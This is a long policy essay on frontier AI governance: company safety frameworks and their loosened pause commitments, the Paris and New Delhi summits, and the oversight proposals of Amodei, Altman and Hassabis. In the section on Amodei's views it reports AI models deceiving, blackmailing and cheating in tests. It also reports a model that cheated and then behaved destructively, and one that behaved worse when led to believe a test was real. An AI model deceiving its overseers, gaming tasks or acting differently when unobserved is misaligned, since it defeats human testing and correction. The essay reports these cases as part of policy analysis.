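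Some of the disagreement comes from the ratio of money to deaths in each definition. California's thresholds of 50 casualties and a billion dollars imply 20 million dollars per casualty. OpenAI's "thousands" and "hundreds of billions" imply roughly 100 million. An expert study described in a later section set the threshold for catastrophe at one million deaths or 100 billion dollars, which is 100,000 dollars per death. Neither invented disaster would meet that threshold. Nobody intended these ratios as the price of a life, and the drafters probably just chose two large round numbers separately. But OpenAI's financial threshold is so high relative to its threshold for deaths that an attack on an economy has to do enormous damage to fall in the same category as a fairly small epidemic.

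The word "catastrophic" covers such different harms mainly because the definitions serve different purposes. Publishing a safety plan, as California requires, costs a large developer relatively little, so the law can apply to harms that a big industrial accident might also cause. OpenAI's framework can require the company to stop developing a model worth billions, and the company reserves that step for much worse harms. Both choices are reasonable for their purposes, but the word causes confusion when people carry it from one setting to another. For example, a minister who has read about "catastrophic risk" in a company's policy, where it suggests the collapse of global systems, might vote on a bill in which it includes an event that puts 51 people in hospital.

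### How the promise to stop changed

OpenAI loosened its position first. Fortune (2025) reported that before April 2025 OpenAI had said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium risk". In the second version, OpenAI dropped the words "low" and "medium", explaining that those levels had played no part in its work, and allowed the release of High models with adequate safeguards. The old and new limits are hard to compare directly because the old one referred to risk and the new one refers to capability, and a High model with good safeguards might not be high-risk.

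A more important change is a new clause that allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements in a field if another developer releases a High or Critical system there without comparable safeguards. Fortune took this to mean that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model once a rival had done so. That could happen, but Fortune's summary omits OpenAI's conditions. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has released such a system, judge that its own change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival.

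Anthropic's change went further. In 2023 the company wrote, in a passage quoted by PC Gamer, that its system of safety levels implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. In October 2024 it still said it was committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the policy with version 3.0. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, calls this the most significant update so far.

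Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends, for instance, that a developer whose models can automate AI research make a strong argument that even states could not use or steal them to cause a catastrophe. But it "cannot commit" to meeting these recommendations alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research, which might make the world less safe. According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

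Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving what it calls a "highly capable" model. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the pace of progress. Progress compounds, so if the effective scale of models normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold at double the pace.

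If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its close competitors can already make that argument, it will delay until its precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers the situation people worry about most, in which Anthropic and a careless rival are level, both have highly capable models, and neither can show that the danger is contained. Anthropic would have no lead, and its competitor would not have strong safeguards. Under the Seoul commitments, a company whose risks were above its own thresholds would have to stop, whatever its rivals were doing. Anthropic's policy would let it continue if it acknowledged the level of risk in a public report and explained why the benefits justified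 it. If its case depended on the danger that other companies' models already posed, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, would both have to approve.

The company clarified in April 2026 that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. It writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the two promises do not cover, but does not commit to it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November.

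Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely believe Anthropic broke its commitments. Some of them concluded that no lab's safety promises were worth anything. Anthropic's argument deserves more respect than that, because a pause by one developer could leave the frontier to less careful ones, and the company explained the change openly instead of quietly ignoring the old rule. But it acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before anyone had tested it. The Seoul commitments were supposed to solve the problem of pausing alone. If 16 competitors all promise to stop at a dangerous point, none loses much by stopping. Anthropic evidently did not expect the others to keep their word, and it may have been right, since no independent body was checking on them.

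### Have the companies kept their word?

Anthropic (2026) has published an unusually specific account of its own lapses. In October 2024 it reviewed the first year of its policy and found four points on which it had fallen short:

- It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced a set of trial tasks for testing autonomy without updating the policy, which one reading of an ambiguous rule required.
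- In some tests it left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- In one field it did not design its tests to show that a model was a safe distance from the danger level, as the policy required.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk, which is easy to accept for the three-day delay. The missing techniques are more worrying, because a test that does not draw out a model's full ability can make a dangerous model look safe, although Anthropic thought a large error unlikely. The company began tracking gaps in its testing methods, but it responded to the missed deadline by extending the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. It also dropped the fixed safety margin because nobody yet knew how to measure one reliably. The reasons for these two changes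 are sensible, but the changes also made the policy easier to comply with.

By early 2026 the main difficulty was deciding whether a model had reached a threshold. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised for models of that strength, and replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

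OpenAI's promise to halt had its first real test that summer. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold, the first the company had placed at that level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

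The framework affected what OpenAI did. The company delayed a valuable product because of a rule it had written for itself, and it tightened its monitoring, which used about 20% more computing, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. It is less clear whether OpenAI followed the rule exactly. The rule called for halting development, but OpenAI spoke of slowing it. The halt also had to last only until the company had specified adequate safeguards, so OpenAI decided for itself when it had done so. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it was still rewriting the framework in mid-August 2026, when Astra was already close to that threshold. By November OpenAI had released Astra to the public.

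The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. Constantin (2026) noted in an update to *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI denies this and says the team remains.

Outside checks are only beginning. In September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Anthropic has promised to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its main procedures, such as publishing its risk reports on schedule. The review will not assess whether Anthropic was right to go ahead with a model.

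## The Paris and New Delhi summits, which turned from risk to adoption

The ministers who met in Seoul hoped to have proposals for shared danger thresholds ready before the next summit, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), which reproduces all three Seoul texts. But the joint statement from Paris, where leaders met on 10 and 11 February 2025, contains no such proposals and doesn't use the words "frontier" or "catastrophic". The declaration that governments agreed on in New Delhi a year later doesn't use the word "risk".

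### The Paris statement

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit. President Emmanuel Macron wanted to present AI as an opportunity, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. He also wanted a big event. Britain had limited its summit to about 100 participants, while France brought in more than 1,000. France also announced over €109 billion in investment commitments.

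The signatories set out six priorities in the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025): wider access to AI, trustworthy systems, innovation without market concentration, good effects on jobs, environmental sustainability and more international cooperation. They also launched a platform for "public interest" AI and welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use.

The Paris summit statement deals with safety in one short paragraph near the end. That paragraph praises the Bletchley and Seoul summits, notes the voluntary commitments made there, and promises to keep addressing the risks of AI to "information integrity", which is the statement's only use of the word "risk".

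CSIS found that many of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments had kept them, but that none presented its safety framework at the event, where they showed new products instead. Participants at some of the roughly 100 side events still discussed losing control of frontier models.

### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the leaders that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety (Roll Call transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and said the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". Near the end he added that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window, but focus matters".

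Vance warned of one danger from AI, its misuse by hostile states. He said authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, and he promised to block them. He also compared AI to a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, a weapon "dangerous in the wrong hands". He did not mention engineered pathogens or systems that escape human control.

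China signed the statement. The United States refused, reportedly because the statement emphasized multilateralism and referred to inclusivity, diversity and the environment, none of which concerns extreme risk.

Britain gave a different reason. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes a government spokesperson as saying that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". PYMNTS, a business news site, cited a British government source who said that Britain had been unable to amend specific language it disliked.

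Not everyone believed this explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with in the statement. In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green thought Britain was aligning itself with the United States and already preferred lighter regulation than the EU. Downing Street denied following Washington. Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The change fits the government's stated reason, but it would also have pleased the US government.

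### Two complaints about a missed opportunity

Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity" in a statement Anthropic published afterwards. He thought AI could amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly would by 2030. He named two security dangers: people outside governments using AI to make weapons of mass destruction, and powerful systems acting on their own in harmful ways. He wanted governments to support testing by outsiders and to make companies disclose how they followed their safety plans.

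This went beyond asking for attention, because enforcement would have bound Anthropic too. But the first item on Amodei's list for the next summit was that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian countries in AI, including by controlling the chip supply. Vance could have agreed with that, because although he and Amodei differed about safety rules, both saw AI as a contest between states.

The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 pause letter, went further than Amodei and urged countries not to sign the statement, which it considered extremely vague and unambitious.

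Tasioulas and his colleagues, who work on the ethics of AI at Oxford, also saw a missed opportunity, in their case because the leading democracies had failed to agree on a shared approach to regulation. They welcomed the move away from what they called "'AI safety' rhetoric, focused on existential threats", whereas Amodei wanted those threats back on the agenda.

### Seven themes in New Delhi

India held the next summit, the first of the series in the Global South, from 16 to 20 February 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The governments organised their declaration around seven themes, which they called "chakras": access to AI resources, economic growth and social good, secure and trusted AI, science, social empowerment, workers' skills, and energy efficiency (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*).

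Each theme comes with one or two voluntary initiatives. For example, the governments took note of a charter on spreading access to the basic resources for AI under the first theme, and of a "commons" through which countries can copy uses of AI that have worked elsewhere under the second. The governments committed to very little, but they were specific about what poorer countries need, such as affordable internet connections.

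The theme closest to extreme risk takes up two short paragraphs. In them the governments wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". "Security aspects" could refer to anything from stolen passwords to biological weapons. The language was softer than at Bletchley, where they had written that deepening their understanding of "potential risks", and of actions to address them, was "especially urgent".

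The governments recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that enable innovation. They also recognised a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of tools, tests and good practice. The declaration does not contain the words "safety" or "harm".

The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) went to one of its working parties on 10 February, so European governments saw a revised draft at least nine days before the final text. It is not public whether any of them asked for stronger wording.

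The United States and Britain both endorsed this declaration. The American decision is easy to understand, since the text stresses voluntary measures and national sovereignty. Michael Kratsios, who heads White House science and technology policy, argued at the summit that AI governance had to be local, according to NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (2026). Britain's decision is harder to explain, because it had refused to sign the Paris statement, saying it covered national security too thinly, and the New Delhi text is hardly better on that point. This gives some support to those who doubted Britain's explanation, though the government may have come to expect less of these summits.

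### What the companies offered

Frontier developers made commitments in New Delhi as they had in Seoul, but on different subjects. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Cohere joined four Indian organisations, according to The Asia Group, a consultancy. They made two promises:

- to publish anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use AI, so that policymakers have better evidence of its effects, as IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* reported;
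- to work with governments on "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise" for testing AI in under-represented languages and cultures, in the wording quoted by Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*.

The second promise might help with safety indirectly, because a developer that tests a model mostly in English could miss a dangerous answer in Tamil. But the stated aim was better performance for more people, and neither promise addresses dangerous capabilities or the conditions under which a company would stop. The Seoul commitments formally remained in place. Five days after the New Delhi announcement, Anthropic replaced the policy under which it had promised not to train models without adequate safeguards.

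Amodei still spoke about danger at the summit. Rediff's *India & AI Misuse* (2026) reports that he was worried about the autonomous behaviour of AI models, their misuse by individuals and governments, and job losses, and that he said India had a central role in dealing with all three. He had listed similar risks after Paris, but without including governments among the possible misusers. Outlook Business' *Benefits of AI to Be Bigger for Global South, India* (2026) reports that he also said AI's benefits would be greater in the Global South than anywhere else, but insisted that AI systems had to be safe, predictable and under human control. Anthropic opened an office in Bengaluru that week, so he was also speaking to future customers.

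### How many governments endorsed the declaration

Reports of the number of endorsers range from 86 to 91, partly because some include only countries and others also include organisations. On 21 February, Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) gave 86 countries and two international organisations, and News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gave the same total, 88.

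The list on the website of the Indian Embassy in Belgrade has 89 names: 87 countries, the European Union, and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a total of 91 countries and organisations. These totals are most likely higher because some governments joined after the summit closed, as New Zealand did with the Bletchley Declaration.

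Counts of the Paris signatories differ too. The Canadian copy lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission, which the BBC reported as "60 countries". CSIS counted 61 signatories.

### The four summit texts compared

The Seoul summit produced more than one text, and the table uses the ministers' statement because it is the fullest. The entries show whether the governments mentioned each subject at all.

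| | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul 2024 (ministers) | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm | Yes | No, but "severe risks" | No | No |
| Loss of control | Yes, as "issues of control" | Yes, as evading human oversight | No | No |
| Biological misuse | Yes, as a concern about biotechnology | Yes, as help with weapons | No | No |
| Cyber misuse | Yes, as a concern about cybersecurity | No | No | No |
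| Frontier models | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Endorsed by the United States | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Endorsed by China | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The ministers in Seoul dropped the word "catastrophic" but were more specific than the governments at Bletchley. They described models that might "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons, and models that might deceive people, get around safeguards, or copy themselves without human approval. They did not list cyberattacks among the severe risks, although the Bletchley governments had named cybersecurity first.

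The leaders at Seoul were much vaguer about frontier AI than their ministers. In a declaration signed by ten countries and the European Union the day before the ministers' statement, they mentioned frontier AI only to recognise its developers' "particular responsibility" and to note the companies' commitments. They also made innovation and inclusivity goals equal to safety, so the shift away from risk had begun nine months before the Paris summit.

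### What the governments' own scientific report found

The Seoul ministers had looked forward to the final version of the scientific review requested at Bletchley. Bengio and his colleagues published it a week before the Paris summit. The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, appeared shortly before the New Delhi summit. Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi Declaration mentions the review.

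The International AI Safety Report 2026 treated extreme risks as serious but unsettled. Its evidence was firmer on misuse than on loss of control, about which experts remained divided.

They also acknowledged how much they did not know. Besides the legal limits on weapons tests, they noted that pre-release tests often fail to predict how a model behaves in use. They described an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may lock in poor rules if they act early but may act only after harm has occurred if they wait for proof.

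A summit text could have reflected all of this in two sentences, one on the evidence about misuse and one on the disagreement about control. The governments at the Bletchley summit did something similar in 2023, when the evidence was weaker.

### The case for changing the subject

Some people thought the earlier summits had focused on the wrong issues. Tasioulas and colleagues valued the Paris statement because it addressed human rights, sustainability, inclusivity and the future of work, which already affect people. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published by the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, praised Vance for rejecting precautionary regulation. Michael Richards of the US Chamber of Commerce called Vance's remarks a "much-needed paradigm shift".

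Vance also said that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would help the public or the incumbent. Tasioulas and colleagues accepted the point but doubted his sincerity, because a government that worried about dominant companies would also enforce competition law against them. Vance's suspicion of incumbents is reasonable, but it only justifies writing the rules carefully, and the Paris statement imposed no rules.

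Developing countries have the best case for shifting the agenda from risk to adoption. If a country's citizens can barely afford an internet connection, slow adoption is itself a harm, and its government gains little from discussing thresholds for models it will never train. But a pandemic started by an AI-designed pathogen would reach poor countries too, and their hospitals would be less able to cope.

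These are good reasons to add subjects to a summit, but weaker reasons to remove extreme risk from its text, because the Bletchley Declaration covered education, health, bias and development as well as catastrophic harm.

### Explaining the change

Wider membership partly explains the summits' turn from risk to adoption. The number of endorsers tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, and a larger group tends to agree on blander language. But India, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Indonesia all endorsed the Bletchley text with "catastrophic" in it, and at Seoul their ministers accepted the detailed warnings about weapons. So the priorities of developing countries explain why new subjects such as adoption were added better than they explain why extreme risk was dropped.

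The change of American government explains less of the turn in Paris than Vance's speech suggests. The Seoul leaders had already used the name "AI Action Summit" in May 2024, and President Trump took office only three weeks before the summit. The United States refused to sign the summit's statement, for reasons that had little to do with extreme risk. French drafters may have softened the text in the hope of an American signature, but no published evidence shows this. American influence is more plausible in New Delhi, where the final wording on voluntary measures and sovereignty matched what the United States wanted, and it endorsed the text.

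Economic competition fits the evidence better, because a host that hopes to attract AI companies has an obvious reason not to open its declaration with a warning about mass death. Macron was seeking investors, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced plans at the same summit to mobilise €200 billion for AI. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* treats Paris as the point at which France and the EU moved towards investment to compete with the United States and China. India also ended its summit with what Nolan called a "$200 billion boost".

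Doubt about the evidence is probably the least important reason for the shift. Many officials had doubts, and some experts still do. But governments softened their language between 2023 and 2026 even as the evidence on biological and cyber misuse grew stronger. If they had mainly been worried about thin evidence, they would have had good reason to cite the review they had commissioned and to ask for more research on the extreme risks, as they did in Seoul.

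The host's choice of subject seems to have mattered most in the turn from risk to adoption, and economic ambition shaped that choice in both France and India. The choice was reversible, since the French government left frontier AI out of its 2025 statement but convened the Paris Call on AI safety and security 21 months later.

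## How Amodei, Altman and Hassabis describe the danger

As governments dropped extreme risk from their summit texts, the heads of three frontier developers wrote about it at greater length than before. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay on the dangers of AI in January 2026 and another on policy in June. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published shorter proposals that summer. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that by mid-July all three wanted outsiders to test frontier models and a body with the power to restrict the most dangerous ones. They agree less about what might go wrong, how soon, and who should have the power to stop it.

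### Fifty million geniuses

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei first describes the kind of AI that worries him. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works through a computer as a remote employee would, and can work on a task for weeks. Its owner can run millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks the reader to imagine being a national security adviser when 50 million people this capable appear somewhere in the world in about 2027.

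Amodei thought AI of this kind could be one or two years away, and that there was a very strong chance it would arrive within a few years. One reason was the "scaling laws", the observation that models improve predictably as developers use more computing power and training tasks. The other was that AI already wrote much of Anthropic's code, so each generation of models sped up work on the next. He acknowledged that progress might be much slower.

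The imaginary adviser has five things to worry about.

| Risk | What could happen | Amodei's main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The AI systems turn against people | Better training, study of models' inner workings, monitoring, transparency laws |
| Misuse for destruction | A terrorist or lone attacker uses them to kill on a large scale | Filters on dangerous answers, screening of gene orders, biological defences |
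| Misuse for seizing power | A government or company uses them to dominate or repress others | Limits on chip sales, bans on mass surveillance and propaganda |
| Economic disruption | Many people lose their jobs, and a few become enormously rich | Better data, help for workers, taxation |
| Indirect effects | Very fast change upsets society in ways nobody planned | Using trustworthy AI to foresee the problems |

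Amodei calls loss of control "autonomy". He rejects the common view, which he attributes to Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, that a model has no more reason to rebel than a robot vacuum cleaner has. Amodei answers that models have already deceived, blackmailed and cheated in tests. He also rejects the opposite view, also common, that training inevitably produces systems that seek power because power helps with almost any goal. He thinks the people who hold this view mistake a "vague conceptual argument" for proof. They assume that a model pursues one goal relentlessly, whereas real models pick up a wide range of humanlike characters from the text they learn from.

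Amodei's own argument needs fewer assumptions. He argues that models behave strangely in many ways their developers did not foresee, that some of this behaviour will be persistent, coherent and destructive, and that the damage will grow with the models' abilities. One of his examples comes from Anthropic's real training environments. Researchers told Claude, the company's model, not to cheat on tasks where cheating was possible. It cheated anyway, and then began to behave destructively in other ways, as though it had taken on the character of a bad person. The researchers solved the problem by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could and explaining that this would help them understand the environments. The example is good evidence that training can go wrong in ways nobody would guess, but it doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is. Amodei writes of a "measurable probability" but never gives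 one.

Amodei argues that few people now have both the skill and the motive to carry out a biological attack. Someone able to make a plague probably has a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose, while an angry loner who wants to kill strangers lacks the skill. A model that guided the loner through each step would remove that protection. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might already double or triple the chance of success in several relevant areas. Sceptics reply that an attacker also needs materials. In response, Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu.

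Amodei thinks the best objection to worrying about AI-assisted biological attacks is one he has rarely heard, that disturbed people may not want to spend months on a weapon that could infect them and that they cannot aim. He would bet against an attack happening immediately once many people are able to carry one out. But over several years and millions of people, he sees a serious risk of a major attack, perhaps with millions of deaths. The size of that risk depends on how many people would try, which nobody knows.

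Amodei is probably more worried about the seizure of power than about terrorism. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger, followed by democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic states with large data centres, and then AI companies, including his own.

Despite all this, he calls humanity's odds "good". He also calls it "fundamentally untenable" to stop AI or even slow it substantially, because other companies would carry on, and authoritarian states would do so even if all the democracies stopped. He would rather deny those states advanced chips and use the lead this gives democracies to build more carefully. Six months later, he signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, as Fortune (2026) reported.

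Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought the essay was worth reading more for its remedies than its warnings. Amodei expected a competent adviser to call the danger perhaps the worst national security threat ever, but the legal remedies he proposed were modest. He wanted the first law for AI companies to make them publish their safety practices and test results. He defended this by arguing that clumsy rules would cause a backlash and that the evidence did not yet justify stronger ones.

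### From aircraft to nuclear material

In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency had been the right policy while nobody knew what form the risks would take, but that "now the risks are clearly here". His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability had alarmed governments. He expected biological risks to follow soon and thought serious autonomy risks might not be far behind.

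He now wanted binding rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American agency that certifies aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test any model above a compute threshold in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers could be government officials or private organisations authorised by the government. If the results were bad enough, the government could block or reverse the model's release. Developers would also have to protect their models' weights from theft and report serious incidents promptly. To prevent favouritism, he would limit the blocking power to the four areas.

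Amodei compares frontier models with aircraft, cars and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill large numbers of people if their makers get them wrong. He calls this a threat to public safety. He adds that the most powerful systems may, perhaps "relatively soon", look more like nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon, and so be "a threat to humanity". Governments might then need "more aggressive" measures, but he doesn't say what those would be or how anyone would know when they were needed.

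The two levels are harder to separate than Amodei suggests. Air safety has improved partly because investigators study each crash and regulators then change the rules. This works because a crash kills a limited number of people and the rest can learn from it. A contagious pathogen, or an AI system that nobody can shut down, might leave no chance to correct the mistake. Yet Amodei lists both biological weapons and loss of control for aviation-style testing, and in the same essay he writes that autonomous misbehaviour could in extreme cases threaten humanity.

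Amodei would not draft the tougher rules now, because Anthropic found with its own safety policy that if it wrote requirements too early, unimportant ones could end up taking 95% of the compliance effort. But he also complains that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to the "country of geniuses". If he is right about the timing, legislators should start on the tougher rules well before they need them.

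### Altman from 2023 to 2026

In May 2023, the month he signed the extinction statement, Altman called for an international agency for AI. In *Governance of superintelligence*, posted that month, he and two OpenAI colleagues suggested that developers could agree, with the agency's backing, to limit how fast frontier AI advanced each year. Over the next two years he put less emphasis on catastrophe. *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat* (Ma, 2024) reported that in July 2024 he presented AI as a contest between "democratic" and "authoritarian" versions of the technology. On 9 February 2025, the day before the Paris summit, he published an essay about how everyone on Earth could use AI to pursue their goals. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman pledges more openness as OpenAI works toward AGI* (2025) quoted a passage in which he worried about inequality, and reported that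 he wanted to spread the benefits, perhaps by giving each person a "compute budget".

In a late 2025 text on AI progress, OpenAI still called the risks of superintelligent systems "potentially catastrophic" and asked whether the whole field should slow down as recursive self-improvement came closer. That autumn, the company also set a goal of building, by March 2028, an AI system that could do research entirely on its own.

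In New Delhi in February 2026, Altman again said the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes. He predicted that by 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them (Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026*). Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* summarises his defence of "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing models in steps so that society can adapt to each one. In May, OpenAI backed a global body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026).

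The fullest statement came on 8 June 2026 in *Built for broad benefit*, a post by Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). They open by comparing AI with the arrival of electricity in rural America and devote most of the post to benefits. In one paragraph they call for an international organisation to reduce "catastrophic risk". They want it to help the world act together, including by "slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety work can keep up. They don't describe the catastrophe or mention pathogens or cyberattacks.

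They also softened the goal for 2028, now expecting that AI systems might do "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by that March, working "in tandem" with people. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* described this as a retreat from full autonomy. The retreat is partial at most, because an automated AI researcher still comes first on their list of goals. They argue that alignment is too hard to solve without AI's help. But a system that speeds up alignment research will probably speed up other AI research too, and they give no reason to expect a greater speedup for alignment.

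Altman presented the idea to G7 leaders on 17 June (Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026)) and in the Financial Times on 1 July. There he proposed a forum, again led by the United States, that would set standards, assess risks impartially and make the technology available to countries and companies that "follow the rules" (SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026)).

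Amodei also wants countries to work together, but in a group that would begin with democracies, share chips among its members and deny them to adversaries. Altman's forum, if it included China, could in principle agree on a slowdown that covered both leading AI powers.

### Hassabis and the standards body

Hassabis expects powerful AI a little later than Amodei does. In 2025 he gave a 50% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the brain, would arrive by the end of the decade. On stage with Amodei at Davos in January 2026, he kept to roughly that timeline, according to the World Economic Forum's *Radio Davos* transcript. He pointed out that a computer can quickly check code or a mathematical proof, but a chemist may have to test a new compound in a laboratory. He also thought AI might still lack one or two things,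 such as the ability to come up with a good scientific question. Amodei told the same interviewer that models might do most or all of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months.

By 14 July, Hassabis was writing in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that AGI was "probably only a few short years away". This fits his earlier forecast, though he no longer gave a percentage. He listed cyberattacks as a present problem, biological and nuclear threats as possible soon, and control of self-improving systems as a challenge "on the horizon". He didn't mention extinction, although he had signed the 2023 statement about it. He told Axios, in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), that today's AI-driven cyber risks were "warning shots", and that within 18 months open models might have much more dangerous capabilities that no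 government could control.

As a remedy, Hassabis proposed a new American standards body. The industry would pay for most of it, the federal government would oversee it, and independent experts would hold a majority on the board. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. The testers would look for dangerous skills in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. If the situation became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Hassabis wanted it running by the end of 2026.

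He would decide which models count as frontier by their scores on a regularly updated set of benchmarks. Amodei and California's legislators would use a compute threshold instead. Benchmarks would catch a dangerous model trained with too little compute to reach the threshold. But testers can run them only once a model exists, whereas California's definition applies to a developer from the start of the training run.

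| | Amodei | Altman | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst harm described in 2026 | Extermination of humanity; global dictatorship | "Catastrophic risk", without details | Biological and nuclear threats; loss of control |
| Timing | Powerful AI possibly by 2027 | Much of OpenAI's research done by AI by March 2028 | AGI in "a few short years" |
| Who sets the limits | The US government, after outside tests | A US-led international forum | An industry-funded body under federal oversight |
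| Compulsory? | Yes, from the start | Compliance earns access | Voluntary at first |

### Three regulators as models

Commentators summed up the proposals as an FAA, a FINRA and an IAEA for AI. FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. The brokers fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. Each comparison involves assumptions about the danger.

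An aviation regulator assumes that inspectors can find a product's faults before the public uses it. In January, Amodei himself gave reasons to doubt that this holds for AI. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recognised during some safety tests that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers altered a test model's internal workings so that it would treat the situation as real, it behaved worse. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, add that there is no settled science of testing frontier models, and that a certificate issued one day means little for a system that keeps changing.

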